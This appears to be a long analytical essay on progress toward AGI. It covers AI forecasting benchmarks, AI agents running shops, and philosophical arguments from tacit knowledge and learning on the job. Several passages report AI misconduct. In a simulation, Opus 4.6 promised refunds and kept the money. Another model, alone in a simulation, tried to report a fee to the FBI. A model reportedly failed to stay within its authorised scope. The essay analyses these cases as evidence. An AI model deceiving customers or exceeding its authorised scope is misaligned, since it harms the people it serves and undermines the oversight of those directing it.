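A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a consultant gives a 70% chance that a client will renew. If the client renews, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

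Averaging scores over many forecasts removes much of the effect of luck. Forecasters also get the best average score by giving their honest estimates. If the true chance of renewal is 70%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.21, while one who says 90% to sound confident will average a worse 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. Scores are comparable only on similar questions, because some questions are easier to predict than others.

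### AI against strong human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the ForecastBench test. Epoch AI explains that the questions come partly from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and partly from databases of things like share prices. Lower scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that superforecasters were still ahead in March 2026. By July the institute thought the best models had probably caught up, and it reported this in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

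Good Judgment disagrees, though it has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute has to account for the gap statistically, which becomes less reliable as time passes.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different problem: a system could look very good on ForecastBench's market questions just by copying the current market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price, which already sums up many people's judgment. By 11 August 2026, it had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, none reliably beat the price after Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters being compared, and neither did the superforecasters' median.

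Comparisons are more convincing when people and machines answer the same new questions during the same period. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) does this. In February, it projected that AI systems would overtake its team of professional forecasters, called Pros, by mid-2027. It then compared ten Pros with a team of the best bots on 99 questions from early 2026. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from chance, but nine of the ten Pros each scored higher than any individual bot.

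On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered subjects such as the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that the work took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

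The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions extend only about four months ahead. The scoring also favours forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which probably helps a program that can check the news on every question every day.

Extensive research may explain much of the AI systems' success. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's judgment is still generally worse than people's but matters less than one might think. People often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of analysis in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A system with a high forecasting score may therefore use less judgment than a person would need to predict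 as well.

Decisions also require forecasting how an action would change an outcome. A consultant deciding whether to call a client today needs to know how the call would affect the chance of renewal, which is harder to forecast than whether the client will renew. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show the effect of a call, since early calls may be associated with lost contracts only because consultants call the touchiest clients first.

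### A prediction from 2025

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Both also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

Humans no longer have the large lead they had in 2025. An AI has beaten every human entrant in an open contest, and the best bots combined perform about as well as a team of Pros. If the prediction meant that AI would stay well behind trained people, it was wrong.

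The prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people still stands, though only just. So far, AI has roughly matched the strongest human forecasters, with the Pro team slightly ahead. The Metaculus Cup didn't test teams on geopolitics, because individual entrants competed on a mixture of topics. A clear win for AI over a team of Pros on a large set of new geopolitical questions would refute the prediction, and given how quickly the gap closed, that could happen soon. Nobody can yet check AI forecasts over several years, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

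### Running a shop

Someone who takes on a whole job has to notice what needs deciding, stick to a budget for weeks and know when to ask for help. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend.

Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it ran the shop badly and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. It also charged $3 for a cola that employees could get free from a nearby fridge, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

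In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. But Claude was still too eager to please. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone mentioned that American law bans trading in onion futures.

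Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but some of its runs failed. In one, it decided the machine's $2 daily fee was fraud and tried to report it to the FBI. In a later version, which lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026.

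These results show progress at staying on task, but a bank balance is a narrow measure of how well someone runs a business. Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised some customers refunds and then kept the money. A real shop would probably lose customers later for doing this, which a one-year simulation may not capture.

Anthropic's records of its staff's work cover a wider range of jobs. On the most open-ended tasks that people gave Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. This rate covers only tasks that someone had already decided were worth doing, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

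### Staying within scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. One reason was that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

That could be a failure of judgment or of motive. An agent allowed to change one program might change another because it misread its instructions or wrongly thought the user would approve. It might also know that the second program was off limits and change it anyway to help finish the task. The reported reason fits either explanation.

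A tester could try to distinguish misunderstanding from motive by stating the limit plainly and having the agent repeat it before starting. If the agent then stopped overstepping, it had probably misunderstood. If it still overstepped, but only when this improved its score, motive would be the better explanation. The refunds in Vending-Bench look like a case of motive, since Opus 4.6 had promised them itself.

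The remedy depends on why the model phoned the client without permission. If it inferred that the consultant would want the call, it needs better judgment about what it may decide alone. If it phoned because saving the contract raises its score, its rewards need to change, and better judgment might only make it more skilful at overstepping.

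## Arguments from tacit knowledge, the body and membership of a society

An AI agent that phones a client without permission may have broken a rule that nobody in the office has stated. A new colleague would learn the rule in a few weeks by watching who phones whom. Several philosophers and social scientists argue that machines will never acquire this kind of knowledge, or won't as long as they learn mainly from text. Some of these arguments date from a time when programmers wrote out everything a computer knew, so they may not apply to machines that learn.

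### Knowledge that nobody can state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, which Fjelland retells, is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the bicycle rights itself as it curves. How sharp the curve has to be depends on the speed:

1 / radius = g × tan(angle of lean) / speed²

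Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, a lean of 5° requires a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. Riders steer the right curve without knowing the formula, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better.

Hubert Dreyfus used this idea against AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He and his brother Stuart later added that beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't, and that experts who try to explain what they do tend to fall back to a lower level of skill. The argument runs:

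1. Experts can't state much of what they know.
2. To put knowledge into a computer, somebody has to state it.
3. So much of what experts know can't be put into a computer.

This was a good argument against expert systems, which programmers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. But the second premise is false for a neural network. An engineer could teach one to balance a bicycle by recording a good rider's lean, speed and steering thousands of times, then adjusting the weights until the network steers as the rider did. Nobody has to write down the formula or even know that one exists.

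Fjelland accepts this much. Expert Go players often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". Yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, after learning from 150,000 human games and then from playing against itself. The philosopher Charles Lowney thinks neural networks even work in a way that resembles Polanyi's account of how people know things. In *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), he explains that Polanyi thought we combine many small clues into a whole, such as a face, and lose sight of the whole when we examine the clues one at a time. A network also combines many inputs into one output through steps that are hard to put into words. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy* (Lowney, 2026), he calls recent progress in AI "a strong validation of Polanyi's insights", although Polanyi himself thought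 tacit knowledge separated people from computers.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who denied that neural networks could. Roughly, Davies requires a single internal state to be responsible for all the cases that a rule covers. A model that had memorised an answer to each wording of Yejin Choi's laundry question wouldn't qualify, but one that handled shirts, towels and trousers through the same mechanism might. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside the network, which makes it a more useful standard than asking whether a model "really" knows something.

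Learning from examples has drawbacks. It is hard to tell what a network has learned, and Fjelland mentions one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The training data must also contain examples of what the network is supposed to learn. A network could learn the consultancy's unwritten rule about phone calls from a log of who called whom, but not from the emails if nobody mentions the rule in them.

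### Words and what they point to

The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived the argument in a book, *Turing's Mistake* (copyright 2027). According to his publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that "elude machine learning": common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He argues that computers can process only what is encoded in a physical form they can recognise, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode this way. He calls this the representation problem.

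"Encoding" knowledge can mean putting it into sentences, which a violinist can't do with her knowledge of bowing, or storing it in any physical form, which training does whenever it changes a network's weights. Cameras can record the path of the violinist's arm, so a machine could have examples to learn from. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand, so he needs another reason to think that this knowledge must fall short of ours.

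His other reason is that words are "symbolic representations of meanings, not the meanings themselves". People's words rest on a lifetime of experience, whereas a language model has only the words. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* similarly distinguishes context, which includes the world we live in, from "co-text", the surrounding text from which a model computes its numbers.

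A consultant who reads that the client's board meets on the 14th may remember a meeting where everyone was waiting for a document that never came. A model has no such memory, but many of the people who wrote its training text had such memories, and their experience affected which words they put together. Pretraining on that text can therefore teach a model that a study arriving on the 30th is useless to the board.

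Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* quotes a *Nature* article that calls language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality", and objects that a machine's text only seems to express knowledge because a reader interprets it that way. This is a fair warning about conversation, where people interpret generously. It's less convincing when an agent reads a description of a fault in a program, fixes it and passes the tests, because the test results don't depend on a reader's interpretation.

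Test results also count against part of Denning's list. The best model in July 2026 did about as well as trained human raters on the paired questions about hidden requirements, such as needing the car at the car wash. Written questions test only part of common sense, but they test enough of it to show that "elude" is too strong a word.

Denning's argument about feelings is stronger. He says a robot that copied the violinist couldn't grasp how she feels when she plays or how the audience feels when it listens. That may be true, but definitions of AGI set out what a system must be able to do, so he would have to name a task that can't be done without the feeling. Tasting a sauce to decide whether it needs salt might be one. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, suggests that chatbots treated glue on pizza as a good idea because they had never tasted glue. However, a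 person who had never tasted glue could still refuse to eat it after reading the label. To show that experience is essential, a critic would have to show that such indirect knowledge isn't enough for the task.

### A body, a childhood and a culture

Dreyfus also argued that computers couldn't be intelligent because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. He drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought we have the concept of a hammer only because we grow up among people who use hammers.

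Fjelland revives this argument, partly to explain why AlphaGo's success doesn't settle the matter. The tacit knowledge needed for Go belongs to an idealised world, he says, quite unlike the one people live in. His own argument is about cause and effect:

1. Human-like intelligence requires causal knowledge.
2. Getting causal knowledge requires intervening in the world, as a physicist does by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.
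3. Computers can't intervene, because they have no bodies and aren't in the world.
4. So computers can't have human-like intelligence.

Intervening helps people learn causes, for instance whether calling a client early does any good. But Fjelland's own examples show that people can also learn causes without intervening. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing people who already smoked with people who didn't, because they couldn't assign volunteers to smoke for decades. In Victorian London, the doctor John Snow compared households by water company and found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 among one company's customers and 37 among another's. He later closed a pump, but the comparison had already suggested that the water was to blame. People can also learn causes from others, which is how most of us know that smoking causes cancer.

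The third premise is also wrong for AI agents. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again has intervened, though only inside a computer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran hundreds of experiments this way.

Fjelland makes claims about all computers, including that they can't answer causal questions or pass the Turing test, but his article doesn't discuss language models. The journal accepted it in May 2020, the month OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. To support his claims, Fjelland describes chatting with Mitsuku, a largely hand-written chatbot that had won a yearly Turing-test contest five times. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb, which he says any child could do.

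The evidence has gone against these claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always identified the problem when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, which is a question about the effect of an action. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Five minutes of small talk isn't a demanding test, but Fjelland expected computers to fail because they have no understanding at all, and a total lack of understanding should have been obvious in that time.

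Dreyfus's own predictions were no better. The sociologist Harry Collins recalls that Dreyfus thought no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess and that computers could never drive cars. In defence of the chess prediction, Collins says that nearly everyone was surprised by how little further ahead a program had to calculate to win. That explains the mistake, but it also shows that Dreyfus was wrong to assume, from how people play chess, that there was no other way to play it well.

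Fjelland's last example comes from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats a waiting room full of terrified patients, and they all get worse. The reader then learns that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland concludes that we can understand the patients only if we know the wider situation, and that we can partly understand it because we, too, are in the world. However, the reader learns about that situation from one sentence. The example shows that a missing fact can ruin an otherwise sensible judgment, and a model can also go badly wrong without that fact.

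Some work does depend on the body. Wallis describes two people carrying a sofa. They may speak to get started, but after that they coordinate by feeling when the other moves or stops. Text contains little of this. Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet that AI wouldn't be able to do certain ordinary things by the end of 2025. Musk didn't take it. *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith, 2024) reproduces the list, which included babysitting in an unfamiliar home and riding a mountain bike through a forest. An AI that can't do these things falls short of a person, but it could still meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical.

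Engineers can also give a computer a body by putting it in a robot. Fjelland's argument that AGI is impossible in principle applies only to computers that lack an upbringing, a culture and a way of acting in the world. It does not show that a computer could never have them.

### Learning to talk like a member

Collins thought Dreyfus had exaggerated the importance of the body. One of his examples was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands, yet she spoke fluently about a world she knew largely from books that others had read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world. Collins thought what mattered was that she had grown up among people who talked to her.

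Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares a person to a thermometer dipped in a liquid. The reading depends on the liquid, and someone's fluency in a language likewise depends on the society around them. His argument is roughly this:

1. Human understanding rests on tacit knowledge that belongs to groups.
2. People acquire this knowledge by spending time in a group, first in the family, then at school and at work.
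3. Language models have processed a great deal of what groups write, but they haven't grown up or worked in one.
4. So they lack understanding that members of the group have.

As Lowney explains, Collins thinks that bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle are tacit only because of human limitations, and that a machine could in principle acquire them. Riding or driving in traffic is different, because it requires knowing what other road users expect, which varies between societies. In 2010 Collins argued that computers would never drive in traffic to a destination. Self-driving cars now do, so either machines can learn some of this collective knowledge or driving requires less of it than he thought.

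His best-known idea here is interactional expertise, which is being fluent in the language of a specialism without being able to practise it. Collins, who isn't a physicist, acquired it over 45 years among scientists who look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. He has twice passed what he calls an Imitation Game, a Turing test between people in which an outsider tries to pass as a member of a group under questioning. He concludes that in some sense "language contains practice", so talking to people who do something can teach you much of what they know about it.

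This helps the case for language models. If Collins could learn to talk like a physicist without building a detector, then a machine doesn't need hands or a laboratory to do the same. Interactional expertise would also be enough for much office work. The manager of a market study may never have designed a survey, but she has to understand the people who design surveys and explain their problems to the client.

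But Collins learned by talking with physicists, who could correct him, whereas a model learns mostly from what people have published. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), he and Simon Thorne draw on a 2014 study of why gravitational-wave physicists ignored a "fringe" paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversations within a small group, and language models can't currently follow those conversations. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and McGann similarly object that enthusiasts treat language as a complete thing that data can fully capture.

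Interactional expertise doesn't give a person or a machine the practical skills of a field. Someone can pass as a physicist in conversation without being able to run a detector, so a model's fluency is no evidence that it can do the work it describes.

### What Collins has said about language models

Collins has partly changed his view. He used to criticise AI for replacing membership of a group with mechanical rules. By 2024 he accepted that language models were going through "something much closer to human socialisation", since they learn from language as people use it and can keep up as it changes. He now thought the main gap was early childhood, when a family teaches a child the difference between truth and lies. Developers try to add this afterwards by training a model to behave acceptably. He blamed the missing stage for ChatGPT making things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed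 six books as his, including one that didn't seem to exist and two that were by other people and had altered titles.

He also suggested that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to get the equivalent of an upbringing, so his argument doesn't rule out machine understanding in principle.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports some tests of language models. In one, the researchers asked a panel of models to write up a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star of 10 solar masses circling a black hole of 1,000. Such a discovery is impossible for two reasons. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, which one or two of the models noticed. LIGO also couldn't detect a pair with such a heavy member, because the frequency of its gravitational waves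 would be too low, and none of the models noticed that.

The second mistake doesn't take 45 years among physicists to find. A standard formula gives the frequency of the waves just before the two objects plunge together:

frequency ≈ 4,400 / total mass in solar masses = 4,400 / 1,010 ≈ 4.4 cycles per second

LIGO can't detect much below about 10 cycles per second. Both the formula and LIGO's range are in published sources, so the models probably failed to use something they had learned rather than lacking knowledge found only in conversation. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for an article instead of asking whether the discovery was possible. Wu, Xue and colleagues similarly found that models given impossible requests often identified a problem and carried on anyway. Asking the models separately whether LIGO could detect such a pair would help show which explanation is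 right.

In their main demonstration, Collins and colleagues gave customised versions of ChatGPT ten papers from viXra, a website for unconventional science, and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. Two experts marked the answers out of ten. On five questions about the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, ordinary GPT-5.1 averaged 7.8, while the customised version scored close to zero.

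The customised chatbots show how easily someone could build one that presents bad science confidently. They are weaker evidence that models can't tell good science from bad, because they were following instructions not to compare the papers with mainstream work. Without those instructions, GPT-5.1 rejected most of the fringe claims. Collins and colleagues think models reject such claims because mainstream views dominate the internet. If so, a model should do worse on a new fringe paper that nobody has answered in print, which researchers could test.

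Some of a group's private judgment also shows in its decisions. Gong and colleagues' models learned some of it from journals' decisions, without access to the editors' conversations. What the models learned transferred poorly between fields, as one would expect if Collins is right that such judgment belongs to particular groups.

Collins and Thorne also argue, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), that much of the apparent progress of language models comes from people writing down and formalising more of what they discuss, so the intelligence lies with the people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues similarly think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). This is a reasonable account of where models' knowledge comes from, but Collins says that human brains, too, mostly extract knowledge from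 the groups around them. Getting knowledge from other people therefore can't by itself make a machine unintelligent, any more than it does a physicist.

### Conversation as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI expert and mathematician, and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. They claim to show mathematically that AGI is impossible. Smith gives a short version:

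1. To do many of the things people do, such as settling a dispute or managing a company, a machine would have to predict how complex systems behave.
2. Nobody can collect data on a complex system that is representative of its future behaviour.
3. A trained model can predict only what its data represents.
4. So no trained model can do these things.

The solar system is simple in this sense, because past observations are a good guide to where the planets will be next year. Smith counts the Chernobyl power station as a simple system in normal operation and a complex one from the start of the power surge in April 1986. Every organism, family and stock exchange is complex. So is every conversation, because no collection of past conversations represents how one remark will lead to the next.

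However, Smith also lists "language production and interpretation" among the few intellectual tasks that AI has already mastered. If conversations are too complex for any trained model, it is hard to see how chatbots can hold them at all. If he answered that chatbots manage only limited conversations, he would be conceding that a model can have some success with a complex system, and we would have to test how far that success goes.

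The argument also seems to rule out human skill with people, since a consultant about to call her client has no representative data either. She may have dealt with a hundred clients, none of them quite like this one, and the client may have a new boss or have slept badly. People manage with only a rough idea of each other, so a machine may need only a rough idea too. AI systems now forecast elections and oil prices about as well as the strongest human forecasters, and Smith would call the systems behind both elections and oil prices complex.

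People manage partly because they don't have to predict very far ahead. Suppose the consultant's estimate of the client's mood is wrong by 1%, and the error doubles with every exchange. After seven exchanges it would be 128%, and her plan for the call would be worthless. Starting with an estimate ten times as accurate would gain her only about three more exchanges (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). But she hears each reply and corrects her estimate, so she seldom has to think more than one or two exchanges ahead. A chatbot also reads each reply before it answers. An email is harder for both, since neither can adjust to the client's reactions partway through.

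Smith adds in a footnote that the book's precise claim is about building a system that simulates or emulates a complex system. He might therefore say that people cope with complex systems in a way that no trained model could copy. The lack of representative data can't establish this, because brains also learn from a limited and unrepresentative past. Smith would need to explain what people have that trained models can't get.

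His candidate is "knowing how", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for skill as opposed to knowledge of facts. Following Polanyi, Smith describes a scientist who notices that two streams of data don't quite match, or who knows whose results to trust. People learn such skills by working alongside someone who already has them. For example, trainee radiologists at first can't see what the expert is describing in an X-ray. Listening to the expert gradually teaches them to see it, which in turn helps them understand what the expert is saying.

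Smith concludes that models based on a "purely rational and discursive conception of human knowledge" can't match this. That description fits Cyc much better than a neural network. The radiology example sounds a little like the training of image models, which learn from pictures paired with descriptions. Trainees also get corrections in real cases, and similar corrections might have kept the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied from giving up on ideas too early. But Pan and colleagues improved a model's choices between directions by training it on how earlier attempts had turned out, so training can teach at least some of this know-how.

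Landgrebe and Smith are right that a good record in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee good results when conditions change. If another company buys the client's firm halfway through the project, a model that has handled a thousand ordinary delays well may misjudge the resulting delay, but the consultant may misjudge it too.

### Limits in principle and limits of text

A thought experiment can separate the two kinds of limit. If a learning machine had a robot body and had spent twenty years talking and working with people, an argument that sets a limit in principle should still apply to it.

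| Argument | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can state tacit knowledge (Polanyi, Dreyfus) | No, because the machine learns without anyone stating it |
| Words lack meaning without experience (Denning) | Only if the experience has to come from a biological body |
| Intelligence needs a body, a childhood and a culture (Dreyfus, Fjelland) | No, because the machine would have some version of each |
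| Understanding comes from membership of a society (Collins) | Probably not, if people had treated it as a member |
| Complex systems yield no representative data (Landgrebe and Smith) | Yes |

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument clearly sets a limit in principle, and it would also rule out human competence unless they can explain why brains are exempt. Denning's argument also sets one if only a living body counts. That version is mainly about what a machine can feel, and it would limit what a machine can do only if some tasks require that feeling.

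The other arguments are more useful as guides to what text leaves out, such as how it feels to carry a load with someone else, or conversation that nobody writes down. How much these gaps matter varies between jobs. Training on text alone is already becoming less common, as developers add images and sound and agents learn from the results of their own actions. Such training is not equivalent to twenty years of living among people, but an argument about systems trained only on text may not apply to the next model.

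A model might not need a body or a childhood to learn the consultancy's unwritten rule about phoning clients. Listening to the team's calls for a few weeks and having somebody correct it when it oversteps might be enough, if the team and its clients agreed to that and the model retained the corrections.

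## Arguments from learning on the job

A consultant who tells an AI model on Monday to ask before phoning a client may have to repeat the instruction on Tuesday, because most models don't retain corrections unless other software saves them. Some critics regard this as the main obstacle to AGI. They think better training data won't remove it, because people learn much of their judgment in a particular workplace, and developers finish training a model before it is used there.

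Feedback at work is sparse, and much of it applies to only one workplace. A new consultant may hear "you should have checked with me first" once, and has to work out from it which decisions she can make alone. At another firm, her manager might complain that she asks too often. Even a huge collection of recorded office work from other firms wouldn't contain her firm's rule.

### A dilemma about office skills

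The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned this view into a dilemma. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser, say, or to build a financial model in Excel. He argues:

1. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, teaching them these skills in advance is pointless.
2. If they won't, AGI isn't near.

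Patel gives an example from a dinner, where a biologist said that her work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the reply overlooks why people are useful, which is that they can learn each task from a few words of explanation. Building a training set for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task, would cost more than it saved.

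Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, it's more efficient to teach a skill once and share it with every copy of the model, but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company.

The claim that advance training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job is weak. Even if models learn on the job as well as people do by 2029, developers can sell models that already know Excel until then. After that, a model that knows Excel should still learn a new job faster, just as a new consultant who knows Excel does. So companies' spending on advance training doesn't show that they expect models to remain bad at learning on the job.

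The claim that AGI isn't near unless models learn on the job depends on how much of a job requires knowledge specific to the workplace. Suppose general skills cover 95 of the 100 small decisions in a consultant's day. An AI could hand the other five to a colleague, but it might need local knowledge to recognise them. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, a system can fall short on a tenth of an occupation's tasks, so an AI that never learned local habits might still qualify. It probably wouldn't meet Patel's own standard, which is to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.

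General skills have improved quickly. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests agents on office tasks such as updating customer records, managing email and scheduling meetings. Agents complete roughly twice as many of these tasks as they did in 2024, and the cost of a given level of performance has fallen a hundredfold. But each task has a known correct result, so the test provides little evidence of how well agents make decisions that depend on the particular office. The dilemma depends on what share of ordinary work those decisions make up, which nobody seems to have measured.

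Learning on the job also comes in degrees. A model might pick up facts about an office but be slow to learn new skills there, so it would need both advance training and some memory. Patel expects gradual progress. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years, and he expects AGI within a decade or two.

A reader's reply to the essay suggests that an AI company could learn even if its individual agents couldn't. Tens of thousands of copies would report which skills they lacked, and the company's AI systems would build training environments for those skills. The process might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still be faster. This could work for identifying macrophages if many labs prepare slides in similar ways. It wouldn't help much with the consultancy's rule about phone calls, because copies at other firms would be learning other rules.

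The same reader thinks AI could shorten the wait by speeding up research into better learning methods. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But the systems might only need to run experiments faster for the people working on it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could already do the engineering, though they chose research directions badly.

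### How much data people need

Sceptics often point out that people learn from far less text than models do. The averages from Tidwell and colleagues' recordings allow a rough comparison. People speak about 12,650 words a day, and somebody usually hears them, so suppose a child hears that many:

12,650 words × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 83 million words

Reading for an hour a day over ten years would add about 44 million words. With television and school lessons included, a generous estimate of the total might be 200 million. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is large but no longer unusual, contains about 8 trillion words, or 40,000 times as many.

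This comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Some of a model's training may make up for the lack of this inheritance. But evolution can't have supplied the missing text, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 750 megabytes, while 10 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, over 50,000 times as much. Babies probably inherit a good way of learning and some useful expectations, but few facts.

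It also leaves out the other senses. Neuroscientists at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking life, two eyes would send roughly 950 terabytes, about 24 times as much as the text. But most of that is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk and to understand other people, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

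The model also learns far more than the child, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry. Even allowing for all this, people seem to learn more from each example. Patel points out that a person with very little training can do useful work operating a robot by remote control, while companies collect examples from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

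However, the ratio of 40,000 doesn't predict how fast a trained model will learn at work. An 18-year-old learns a new office rule quickly because she already knows so much. A pretrained model also knows a great deal, and it can often follow a new rule after reading it once. On the job, it matters more whether the model still follows the rule a month later and can tell which other situations the rule covers.

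### Learning from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, also think that training on human data has limits, but they are optimistic about what could replace it. They argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model trained to satisfy human raters can't discover strategies the raters undervalue. They want agents to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, an expert can only predict from a recipe how good a cake will be, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted.

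An agent that maximised a single measurement could do harm, so one proposal is to let the user's goal determine which measurements count. A health assistant might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. This shows how much an agent can learn by practising when a program can check every attempt. Wei's verifier's law would predict much slower progress on calls to clients, where success is harder to check.

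For those calls, the grounded reward is whether the client renews, which the agent may not learn for a year. An agent with 20 clients a year would need about 29 years to find out reliably whether calling early raises renewals from 70% to 80%. A thousand copies of the agent could collect enough cases in the first year, but calling early might work at one firm and not at another. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, take time, and they also want agents to learn to predict the consequences of their actions. An agent that could predict renewals from a client's tone on the phone would learn much faster, as people do.

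Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. There would be convincing evidence for this approach if an agent started an ordinary job at the level of a model trained on human data, learned only from the results of its own work, and after a year outperformed experienced staff on new cases. If such agents kept stalling near their starting level despite having plenty of results to learn from, that would be evidence against the whole approach.

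### Taste and the freedom to explore

Some researchers think models most lack control over their own exploration. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in a successful attempt, so on this view a model learns to choose good projects only if it chooses projects during training. Similarly, a child learns more about which questions are worth asking by picking her own question for a science fair, designing the experiment and watching it fail than by carrying out the teacher's experiment, which mostly teaches her how to carry out experiments.

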